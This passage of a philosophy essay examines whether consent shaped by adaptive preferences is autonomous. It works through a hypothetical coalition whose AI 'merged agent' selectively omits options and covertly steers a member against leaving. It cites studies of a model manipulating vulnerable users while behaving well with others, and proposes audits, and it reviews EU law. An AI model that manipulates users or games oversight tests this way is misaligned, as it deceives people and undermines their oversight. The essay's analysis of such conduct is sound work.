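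With an adapted preference, nonalienation is in doubt. Mara still makes the final decision about whether she stays, though she doesn't control which alternatives the agent lists. But the values behind her answer may not be fully hers. Philosophers call this an autonomy deficit, a feature of a preference that makes consent based on it less than fully the person's own.

### When an injustice shapes the preference

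Enoch argues that a preference can fit everything else a person wants, including her wishes about what to want, and still not be her own. His example is a woman in a strongly patriarchal society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. She wants to do this, and she is glad that she wants to. Her lack of inner conflict seems to show how deep the oppression goes, and it hardly makes her more autonomous.

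He also doesn't think the problem is what she wants. In a society where nobody expected it, a woman might go hungry for her husband purely out of love, and her choice could be autonomous. If someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still not be fully that person's own.

Enoch therefore looks at how the preference arose. On his criterion, a preference has an autonomy deficit if an injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way, even if she fully endorses it. The fox's preference in the fable has no such deficit, because nobody wronged him. But if the grapes had been rightfully his and within easy reach until Aesop took them away, and he had then stopped wanting them, his new preference would have a deficit.

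The words "in the appropriate way" exclude cases like that of a man whose kidnapper keeps him for years in a room with little besides a piano. He comes to love playing, and still loves it after his release. He might never have touched a piano without the kidnapping, but Enoch thinks the preference is his own, because the injustice of his confinement has little to do with how he came to enjoy playing. Enoch admits he cannot say exactly which causal histories count, and he relies partly on intuition to recognise those that don't.

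The more serious an injustice was, and the larger the part it played in forming a preference, the less autonomous that preference is. If Mara would have come to prefer the coalition anyway because it served her so well, her preference may be autonomous even though the injustice alone would have been enough to produce it. False beliefs and inner conflict can also weaken consent, and Enoch doesn't claim that injustice is the only source of a deficit in autonomy.

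An injustice may weaken consent even if the party relying on that consent didn't commit it. In one of Enoch's examples, someone lies to a young musician about her prospects. She comes to prefer philosophy to music and lets you take her instruments. Her permission may lack its full force even though you never lied to her. Members' consent to a coalition could likewise be weak even if the coalition didn't commit the injustice that shaped their preferences.

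### When the explanation has to stay hidden

Colburn thinks adaptive preferences are faulty because they result from covert influence, meaning influence that explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about it. He thinks such influence undermines autonomy whether or not anyone has been unjust, because he takes autonomy to be deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly.

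He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. In the interval, people want ice cream and think they know why. If they learned about the adverts, some might find their own reasons for wanting it, while others might regard the wish as an unwelcome craving. Either way, they would no longer have a wish that they sincerely regard as their own but that the adverts alone explain.

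Crisp also asks what would happen if advertisers stated their method openly. A cosmetics company may sell more by linking its brand to an unconscious desire for adventure, but it would look ridiculous if it told adventurous people to buy its cosmetics for that reason. The same question applies to Mara's briefings. If she read on the first page that the agent had left out the quickest way to leave so that she would stop thinking about leaving, the omission would probably stop working.

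This test does not require a theory of justice, and it covers the fox, which Enoch's criterion does not. But it seems to miss injustices that people know about. The woman who goes hungry may know that her upbringing taught her to want this, and still want it.

Colburn's later paper, *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), makes the stronger proposal that satisfying a preference improves a person's life only if the preference has no covert explanation. On this view, a merged agent that covertly changed Mara's wants and then satisfied them would count many satisfied wants as successes even though satisfying them did her no good. This seems too strong, since people can still enjoy ice cream they bought because of a hidden advert.

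### Two objections to the injustice criterion

Pettigrew (2024) argues in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that some preferences formed under oppression are autonomous. In his example, a gay man in a severely homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He cannot by himself stop police intimidation and street attacks, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value their shared work so much that he would choose it even if he could end the oppression alone. Oppression directly caused this adaptive preference, but Pettigrew hesitates to say that it is not the man's own.

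Something similar could happen to Mara. Suppose large companies routinely cheat people who bargain alone. She would rather have managed by herself, joins the coalition reluctantly, and after some years values acting together with her neighbours. On Enoch's criterion, her consent has a deficit because of the companies' cheating, even though the coalition protects her from it. Enoch could reply that she and the activist have since made their preferences their own, which is an exception he allows. But he would then be relying heavily on that exception, and he concedes that it needs a fuller theory than he gives.

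Pettigrew also argues that Enoch's criterion may be circular. One sign that a system is unjust is that people in it do not get what they want, or get only what a bad kind of adaptation has made them want. If a system gives people exactly the preferences it then satisfies, whether it is unjust depends partly on whether those preferences are bad adaptations. But according to Enoch, whether they are bad adaptations depends partly on whether the system is unjust.

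Pettigrew illustrates this with a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing one's own interests. Women have become somewhat more altruistic and men somewhat more self-centred, so everyone is satisfied, and none of their preferences is bad in itself. He means that there may be no fact about whether this society is oppressive, not merely that it would be hard to find out.

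A merged agent fits this description closely if it shapes its members' wants and then satisfies them. Real societies usually do both imperfectly, so some people remain dissatisfied and complain. The merged agent could fit Mara's wants to what it can supply, and what it supplies to her wants, until she had no complaints left. Neither her wishes nor her contentment would then show whether the coalition treats her unjustly.

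Mara lived outside the coalition before she joined. If the agent promised her complete briefings when she joined and then left out the one-week provider, it broke its promise and wronged her, whether or not she is now content. Enoch's account requires this kind of injustice. He says the injustice cannot consist merely in the damage to the preference's autonomy, though an earlier violation of autonomy can count. Pettigrew's objection is much harder to answer for Mara's daughter, who was enrolled at birth, never agreed to any terms, and learned inside the coalition what to expect from it.

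Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, offers one possible answer. It holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power over them, even if that person uses it kindly. A paper in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) proposes the concept of second-order domination, in which some social groups have disproportionate influence over how adaptive preferences form. It compares these groups to a benevolent monarch who stops citizens from dominating each other but dominates them herself. If the idea extends to AI agents, a merged agent could wrong Mara's daughter by having such influence over her preferences, even if it satisfied all her wishes. But parents also strongly influence what their children want, so the proposal needs an account of when influence is disproportionate.

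### Room and resources for making up one's mind

Pettigrew has since made his own proposal in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association). He asks why some preferences formed partly by unjust social pressure can ground effective consent while others cannot, and argues that it depends on the mechanism that formed the preference.

Suppose your family punished you whenever you sought anything for yourself. You lost your selfish wishes, which removed the danger of showing them, and now you always want others to have what they want. For that reason, you offer a visitor an ornament from your bookshelf. Pettigrew thinks the visitor does some wrong by taking it, though perhaps less than by taking it without an offer.

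In another case, a patient agrees to an operation that may cure or kill them. Without it, they will become unable to work, and they grew up in a society whose schools, films and politicians all teach that only productive lives are valuable. Pettigrew suggests that their consent is also less than fully effective, because their society has given them so little access to other ways of thinking.

Pettigrew contrasts these cases with that of Holt, who never wanted children but has one because of unjust pressure from a partner and society. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. Games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem part of forming a bond. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, because the new preference came from attention to parenthood itself.

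He thinks the mechanisms differ in how much room and what resources they leave for free agency. Threats of punishment leave people little room to decide what to prefer. One-sided information may leave them room but deprive them of the resources they need. People unjustly forced into long contact with something can still make up their own minds about it.

Holt's case is less clear than Pettigrew suggests. Gilbert and Ebert's students came to like a photograph more when they could not exchange it, and Holt cannot give the child back, so part of Holt's change of heart might have the same cause. Holt might be unable to distinguish this from the effect of paying attention.

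Still, the proposal may help with the circularity problem. An inspector can check whether Mara has other sources of information, and whether anyone penalises members who ask about leaving, without first deciding whether the coalition is just. Pettigrew does not use his proposal this way, since he takes the injustice for granted. But a lack of room and resources seems a good reason to doubt someone's consent even when it is unclear whether anyone has treated them unjustly.

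### Three ways Mara could have come to want to stay

Suppose Mara once wanted a delegate of her own, and would now prefer the coalition even if she could easily have one. Her preference could have changed in at least three ways:

- Selective briefings. Every sentence she read was true, but the agent never listed the one-week provider, and she stopped wanting what seemed out of reach.
- Hidden steering. The agent learned which wording and timing made members lose interest in leaving, and used them on her without telling her.
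- Long experience. She saw a full list every year, and ten years of good service changed her mind.

The table applies the three views to these cases. Its entries for Pettigrew's view count a lack of room or resources as itself a reason for doubt, without assuming that the coalition is unjust.

| View | Selective briefings | Hidden steering | Long experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch: injustice | Weak consent if the agent owed her the full list | Weak consent if the agent also wronged her in some other way | Strong consent |
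| Colburn: covert influence | Weak consent, because her wish faded for a reason she could not have accepted openly | Weak consent if the steering works only in secret | Strong consent |
| Pettigrew: mechanism | Weak consent, because she lacked information she needed | Weak consent, because she had little room to decide | Strong consent |

On Enoch's view, the case of selective briefings depends on what the agent owed Mara. A shop has no duty to tell customers about its competitors, but an adviser trusted to compare people's options must mention the good ones. The merged agent is more like the adviser, because it took over from the delegate who used to compare Mara's options and it presents its list as an account of her alternatives. If it therefore owed her the full list, Enoch would also find a deficit.

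The case would be different if Mara still wanted a good delegate of her own and preferred the coalition only to the poor alternatives on the list. She could then explain her choice correctly without knowing about the missing provider. Colburn would find no covert influence, and Enoch would not call her preference adaptive. Her consent would still be badly informed, but that is a more ordinary defect, and the usual remedy is to tell her about the missing provider.

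Hidden steering seems the worst of the three, but Enoch's criterion has some difficulty with it. If the only thing wrong with the steering is that it makes her preference less autonomous, he cannot use that wrong to explain why it is less autonomous. He would need another wrong, such as a broken promise of neutral briefings or the use of medical records she handed over for another purpose. He allows that a preference can be less autonomous for other reasons, so he could also count manipulation as one of them.

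Colburn's view directly addresses hidden steering that depends on secrecy. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from changing their attitudes. The warnings were general and told people less than a full explanation would, so the finding is not quite a counterexample. An agent that could tell Mara exactly how it was influencing her, and still succeed, would not be using covert influence in Colburn's sense, but it would hardly be treating her better than an agent that relied on secrecy.

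All three views accept consent that comes from long experience. Enoch and Pettigrew might accept such consent from Mara even if the coalition had unjustly refused to let her go in her third year. Like the pianist and Holt, she could have come to value the coalition for what it was, even though it had wrongly kept her from leaving. If she came to value it only because she could not leave, the refusal would count against her consent.

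However, the pianist heard the piano himself, while Mara may know only from the merged agent whether her own delegate would have got her a better deal. So even long experience of membership gives limited support to a preference for the coalition over independence.

### Permission given when joining

Suppose that when Mara joined, she signed a clause letting the merged agent choose what she would read about alternatives. If she understood it and freely agreed, the agent might not wrong her by leaving out a provider, but her later decision to stay might still not be fully her own.

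Colburn considers a person who has tried and failed to change his own desires, and who then asks an expert to change them covertly. Colburn counts this as character planning because the decision to use covert techniques is not itself covert. On this view, Mara could ask the agent to help her stop longing for independence and still be in charge of her own character.

Enoch is more doubtful. He thinks that a person who deliberately arranges to be less autonomous later will not be fully autonomous then, though he finds such cases complicated. A coalition that had Mara's permission to influence her could therefore cite that permission, but it could not count each later renewal as independent support for the arrangement.

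It is also unclear how long such a permission should last. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses temporary and lasting changes that people can foresee in themselves. Someone who wants to spend five minutes on social media may know that once they log on they will want thirty, and will regret it afterwards, so they can install an app that logs them off after five. Someone who adopts a child may expect to value family life more permanently. Pettigrew observes that people are more willing to side with the earlier preference when the later one is brief.

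If Mara wishes to leave whenever she sees an advert, but the wish passes after a week, a clause that keeps adverts away from her resembles the app. If the wish lasts for months, the same clause lets the person she was ten years ago overrule the person she is now. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to a theory on which people must stick to whatever plan they once thought best, since they could then never rationally form new preferences and act on them. The coalition adds a further difficulty, because the agent's choice of what she reads may determine whether her wish lasts a week or a year.

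A broad permission may also fail to cover what the agent later does. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) argue that consent normally has a specific purpose, foreseeable results and a way to withdraw, and that generative AI undermines all three. A voice actor might agree to record audiobooks, and a system trained on the recordings could imitate the actor making a political endorsement. Likewise, permission to choose what Mara reads does not obviously include permission to choose it so that she will want to stay. She also cannot foresee ten years of briefings from an agent that may change during that time.

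Pistilli and Trevelin are concerned with personal data, which is hard to withdraw because it still influences any model trained on it. Mara could withdraw her permission simply by saying so, but the briefings may affect whether she thinks of doing so. Her clause would therefore justify more if it named its purpose, expired after a year, and did not let the agent hide how to withdraw.

### Endorsing the preference later

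Enoch thinks people can make a preference their own even if it began with an autonomy deficit. He suggests they may have to understand the deficit and where it came from, and then endorse the preference. Their motives for endorsing it should also be free of such a deficit.

Suppose that in Mara's tenth year, an outside auditor shows her all her old lists and the provider that was missing from them. She talks to people who have left, thinks it over for a month, and still wants to stay. Her consent could be strong from then on. But it would not make her earlier renewals better informed, or show that the agent was right to hide the provider. She might forgive the agent, but it did not have her permission when it left the provider out.

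Colburn's view gives a similar result for a different reason. Once Mara knows why her wish to leave faded, she will either find other reasons for staying or disown her preference to stay. His view requires more trust in her reasons than Enoch's does, since people are good at inventing reasons for what they already want.

Ticking "I endorse my wish to stay" on the renewal form would add very little to Mara's consent. Pettigrew points out that people's wishes about what to want often change along with their other wants. A new parent, for example, may come to prefer family life and also to want to be someone who prefers it. The same briefings could have produced both Mara's wish to stay and her endorsement of it.

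It is more reasonable to require that she has seen information that the agent did not select and that might have changed her mind than to require that the agent influenced none of her motives. After ten years, the agent would have influenced nearly all of them, so under the stricter requirement she could never make a preference about the coalition her own.

### Weak consent and interference

If Mara's consent is weak, that alone does not justify a regulator in taking her out of the coalition for her own good. Enoch reaches what he calls a dangerous conclusion, that choices shaped by injustice lose some or all of the protection from interference that autonomous choices have. But losing that protection is not itself a reason to interfere. The regulator would need another reason, for example that the coalition was losing her savings.

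Even if Mara's consent to staying is weak, there could be stronger reasons against overriding it. Her sovereignty is still at stake, because a regulator who ignores her answer takes the final decision away from her. Officials may be wrong about why she wants to stay, and interference often costs a lot and only partly works. Staying may also be her best available option. Finally, weak consent to staying is not consent to leaving, so a regulator who removed her would replace an arrangement she weakly consents to with one she hasn't consented to at all.

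Mara's consent may also cover less than the coalition claims. Enoch argues that consent is often comparative. If Mara chooses the coalition over a six-month wait for a delegate, she agrees to the coalition rather than the wait, but not to having only those two options. So even if her choice to stay were fully autonomous, it could not justify the agent in hiding a third option.

Weak consent matters most for those who rely on it. The coalition cannot treat Mara's renewal as full permission to keep managing her money, and it should fix whatever weakened her consent. The state can change her circumstances without overruling her, by requiring complete lists or making sure independent providers exist. Enoch thinks the state may already have failed someone who faces such a choice without decent options.

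Other people may also have less reason to help with a choice that injustice has shaped. Enoch compares this to helping a friend with a somewhat ill-conceived project, which we often have reason to do because the project is the friend's own. A city might therefore decide not to subsidise Mara's membership but leave her free to keep it.

A similar question arises in medical ethics. In *First among equals?*, Pennings and Symons consider how much weight to give patients' preferences that rest on social injustice and may perpetuate it, and whether some autonomous preferences call for more scrutiny than others. Extra scrutiny is often a sensible response to doubt, since a doctor can ask a patient more questions before accepting or refusing a decision.

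The level of scrutiny should depend on what the consent would permit. If Mara can change her mind next year, somewhat weak consent may be enough to renew her membership. It would not be enough for a new contract in which she gives up the right to leave.

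## Checking a member's wish to stay

The weight Mara's "stay" deserves depends partly on her reasons, which she may not know. The coalition may be her best option, she may lose too much by leaving, she may have a false belief about life outside, or her preference may have adapted to her situation. At least four checks could help tell these reasons apart. Nobody has tried them on a merged agent, so Mara's results here are invented.

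### Advice from outside the coalition

The simplest check is to give Mara information and advice from someone the merged agent doesn't control. An adviser could tell her about the one-week provider, what it charges, and how its clients have done. If she then asks to leave, she was probably staying because of a false belief. If she accepts the facts and still wants to stay, a false belief is no longer a good explanation for her wish.

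The adviser can narrow down Mara's reasons further by comparing offers. Suppose the provider would get her the same prices, move her affairs for free, and oppose the night-time deliveries she used to complain about. She accepts all of this and can't name anything the coalition does better, but says she isn't interested in having her own delegate any more. That would be a sign of adaptation, but not proof, because people often have good reasons they can't put into words.

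Advisers shape preferences too. One who earns a commission from the provider will want Mara to leave, and even an unpaid adviser has to decide what to mention first. If Mara says "leave" on the day she gets the advice, her answer may only reflect how persuasive the adviser was. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI systems with expert human persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded five to ten months later. It would help to ask Mara again after a few months, and to pay the adviser the same fee whatever she decides. She could also hear from a second adviser who likes the coalition.

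### An adviser that asks questions

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) proposes AI advisers that would mainly ask people questions. He offers them as an alternative to nudges, which influence people's choices by how the options are presented, without removing any. For example, an employer may nudge staff to save for a pension by enrolling them unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, has suggested that AI could tailor them to each person.

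Koralus thinks this would make nudges harder to control. If everyone gets a different nudge, people have no shared experience to discuss and will struggle to hold anyone to account. A central system would also apply its own model of the world to everybody's decisions. Koralus contrasts this with markets and science, which correct mistakes because many people make separate decisions and learn from the results. He adds that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An AI that helps with most of those decisions could therefore influence later ones about whether to keep using it, which is close to Mara's situation.

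His alternative is decentralised truth-seeking, in which people own personal AI systems that help them reach their own judgements, much as a good philosophy tutor does. The systems would aim for what he calls erotetic equilibrium, where a person would keep their judgement whichever further questions they considered, within an appropriate range. In his example, someone in a hurry orders fish from a good restaurant nearby, and would have made the same choice after long reflection. A banner showing the most popular dishes might make them order something else for fear of missing out, which is a reason they would reject after a little thought.

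An adviser of this kind might ask Mara when she stopped wanting her own delegate, or how she knows that people outside get worse deals. She would choose the adviser from a market of competing systems, and her conversations with it would be private. Its questions would come from communities she had decided to join.

Koralus acknowledges that a tutor's view guides which questions come up, although the student may answer them differently. He also thinks nobody can settle once and for all which questions a person ought to consider. Someone enjoying dinner with friends doesn't have to ask whether another table has better company. This seems right about dinner, but a merged agent could use the same argument to avoid any discussion of leaving.

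An adapted preference might also survive every question, just as the fox can keep replying that the grapes are green. Questions are more likely to expose a hasty or misinformed "stay" than an adapted one. Koralus offers design requirements, not a tested system, and he expects serious technical difficulties. The coalition faces a further problem, because an AI that Mara owned and that answered only to her would be much of what she gave up when her delegate merged.

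### What Mara wanted before she joined

For the second check, Mara writes down her aims before the merger and leaves the record with someone other than the merged agent. She could include how much money she would give up to have a delegate that answers only to her, and what would make her leave. The record is better than asking her later what she used to want, because her memory of her old aims may have changed along with the aims.

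Mara's record of her aims is most useful for ruling out the difficulty of leaving as the only reason she wants to stay. If she still has the aims she wrote down and they favour independence, she is probably staying because leaving is too hard, or because she wrongly thinks it is. If her aims have changed, difficulty alone can't explain her answer. The record also makes it harder to claim that the coalition was always her best option by her own standards.

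Suppose she wrote that she would accept 5 per cent less money to have her own delegate. Six years later, she wouldn't want one even if it earned her the same. Her preference began to shift in the year independent providers disappeared from her list, and nothing else about her life or the coalition's service changed that year. This would be fairly good evidence of adaptation, more because of the timing than the size of the change.

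But people legitimately change their minds. Mara had never belonged to a coalition when she wrote down her aims, so she was guessing what membership would be like. She may since have had a child, or found that she enjoys not thinking about electricity contracts. An inspector could compare her with similar people who wrote down their aims at the same time but never joined. That would account for changes that come with age or a bad economy, but it would not separate what Mara learned as a member from what she adapted to, because people who never joined did neither.

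The record should therefore prompt questions and not bind anyone. For Mara's daughter, enrolled at birth, there would be no record at all.

### Different briefings for different members

An inspector could also vary how members' information is curated. Suppose the inspector randomly divides 2,000 members into two equal groups. For three years, one group gets the merged agent's usual briefing, and the other gets a briefing by outsiders that lists every provider. Because the division is random, about as many people in each group should really be better off in the coalition, and both groups face the same difficulties in leaving. Neither the benefits of staying nor the difficulties of leaving can therefore explain a large difference in how many want to leave.

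An inspector can estimate how much of the difference between two groups comes from false beliefs. Suppose 6 per cent of the first group and 15 per cent of the second want to leave. The inspector gives everyone the same correct facts and asks again. If the first group rises to 10 per cent and the second stays at 15, false beliefs account for 4 of the 9 points. The remaining 5 points may come from adaptation, though with groups of this size the true figure could be anywhere from about 2 to 8. Some members may also still half believe what three years of briefings taught them, even after reading the correct facts.

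This check gives the inspector much more information about the group than about Mara. If she is in the first group, she is one of 900 who still want to stay. If we take the 5 points at face value, at least 50 of those 900 would have wanted to leave if they had read the fuller briefing. Knowing nothing else about her, the inspector could say only that the chance she is one of them is at least 1 in 18.

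The comparison also misses anything that affects both groups. For example, it would not detect the effect of all the independent providers closing. The natural-shift baseline in Carroll and colleagues' simulation has the same limitation.

The strongest objection is that the merged agent may design the test. It could make the fuller briefing so long that nobody reads it, or treat members better during the weeks before the inspector asks. Even a fairly run test could miss harm to a few people. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate the 2 per cent of users who were vulnerable, while behaving well with the rest. In a group of 1,000, that is 20 people. If the agent changed the minds of all 20, the groups would differ by 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

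So someone outside the coalition should choose the groups, write the comparison briefing and ask the question. That person would also need to look separately at members who are lonely, ill or short of money, and the coalition would have to let the outsider identify those members.

### A trial period outside

The last check is to let Mara live outside the coalition for three months, with her own delegate and control of her money, while the coalition keeps her place open. If the coalition pays for the move in both directions, she can't be going back merely because leaving costs too much. She also experiences independence for herself, which should correct many false beliefs about it.

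The result would be positive if Mara said beforehand that she had no interest in leaving but, after a few weeks outside, didn't want to go back. It would be more convincing if an adviser had already given her the facts and her new delegate performed as the adviser had predicted. She would then have learned little outside, so an old wish coming back would explain her change of mind better than a corrected belief would. The result would be more convincing still if she now wanted roughly what she wrote down before joining.

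She might still have learned something no adviser could tell her, such as how it feels to make her own decisions. Or she may only have lost a habit, as people may have in the month without Facebook. The provider will also behave better than usual during a trial.

If Mara goes back, the result means much less, because a lost wish may return slowly. If one in ten adapted members recovers the wish to leave each year, as in the earlier invented example, only about 26 of 1,000 would recover it during a three-month trial. The other 974 would go back and say they like the coalition. The first months are also likely to be the worst, since Mara has to relearn how to instruct a delegate and check its work. A year-long trial would be fairer, but fewer people would agree to it, and most of those who did would already be curious about leaving.

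A coalition that offered members only short trials outside it could collect many reassuring answers. It would be reasonable to treat a member's decision to remain outside as evidence that her earlier wish to stay was adaptive, and to leave the question open if she returns.

### What European law already requires

Some European Union rules already contain parts of these checks, although legislators did not write them for merged agents. The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) requires an organisation that relies on consent to process personal data to be able to show that the person consented. People may withdraw consent at any time, and under Article 7, reproduced in Algolia's *Chapter II Principles*, "it shall be as easy to withdraw as to give consent". According to the recitals that accompany Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 7 GDPR Conditions for consent*,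 consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice or would suffer for withdrawing it.

Silence doesn't count as consent either. Bird & Bird's *Consent* quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that merely continuing to use a website is not consent. By the same reasoning, a coalition that relied on consent could not treat Mara's failure to cancel as permission to keep using her data.

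These conditions on consent cover her data, not her membership, so withdrawing consent would not get her money back or set up a new delegate. They also don't apply if the coalition has another legal ground for using the data, such as needing it to carry out its contract with her. The rule on equal ease covers only the procedure. If Mara joined with one click, she must be able to withdraw consent about as easily, but that is little help if ten years of briefings have left her with no wish to withdraw it.

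The EU's AI Act deals more directly with influence. Article 5(1)(a), as worded on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques which materially distort behaviour by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only when several conditions are met together. The technique must lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and the result must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The manipulation need not be intentional, but lawful persuasion is exempt.

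Hidden steering of Mara could well fall under the ban, and leaving the best provider off a supposedly complete list might count as deceptive. According to the unofficial guide *Prohibited AI Practices*, consent cannot make a banned practice lawful, so her signature on a clause allowing the steering would make no difference. The main gap is that the ban requires significant harm. The Commission's guidelines, as the Future of Privacy Forum describes them, recognise financial, physical and psychological harm. It would be hard to show any of these if Mara is prosperous and content, and has lost only her wish for independence and the ability to run her own affairs. The ban also doesn't cover adaptation that happens without a banned technique, for example because every other provider has closed.

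Authorities have little experience with the ban so far. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the rules for enforcing it apply. An earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series gives a date one year earlier, but found that about a year after the ban began, no authority had announced any action. Most member states told the Commission that they saw no need to change the list of banned practices yet, but the Commission singled out manipulative interfaces, addictive design and AI companions for monitoring.

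Article 38 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) comes closest to regulating curation. It requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone. The text in Prighter's *Recommender systems* also covers very large search engines. Companies may not welcome this duty. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), Amazon asked the court to annul its designation as a very large platform or, failing that, its obligation to offer this option.

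An option without profiling would stop the merged agent from adjusting Mara's list to her weaknesses. The list could still be incomplete, because the agent could leave the one-week provider off everyone's list.

The same Act has useful rules about who does the checking. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors' fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Regulators can require a platform to explain how its recommender system works and how the company tests it, and to give data to approved researchers who are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Similar rules for merged agents would make it harder for an agent to design its own test.

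However, "very large" means at least 45 million users in the EU, and Mara's coalition has 10,000 members. The coalition probably wouldn't count as an online platform at all, because the Act defines platforms as services that spread their users' information to the public, and her briefing is private.
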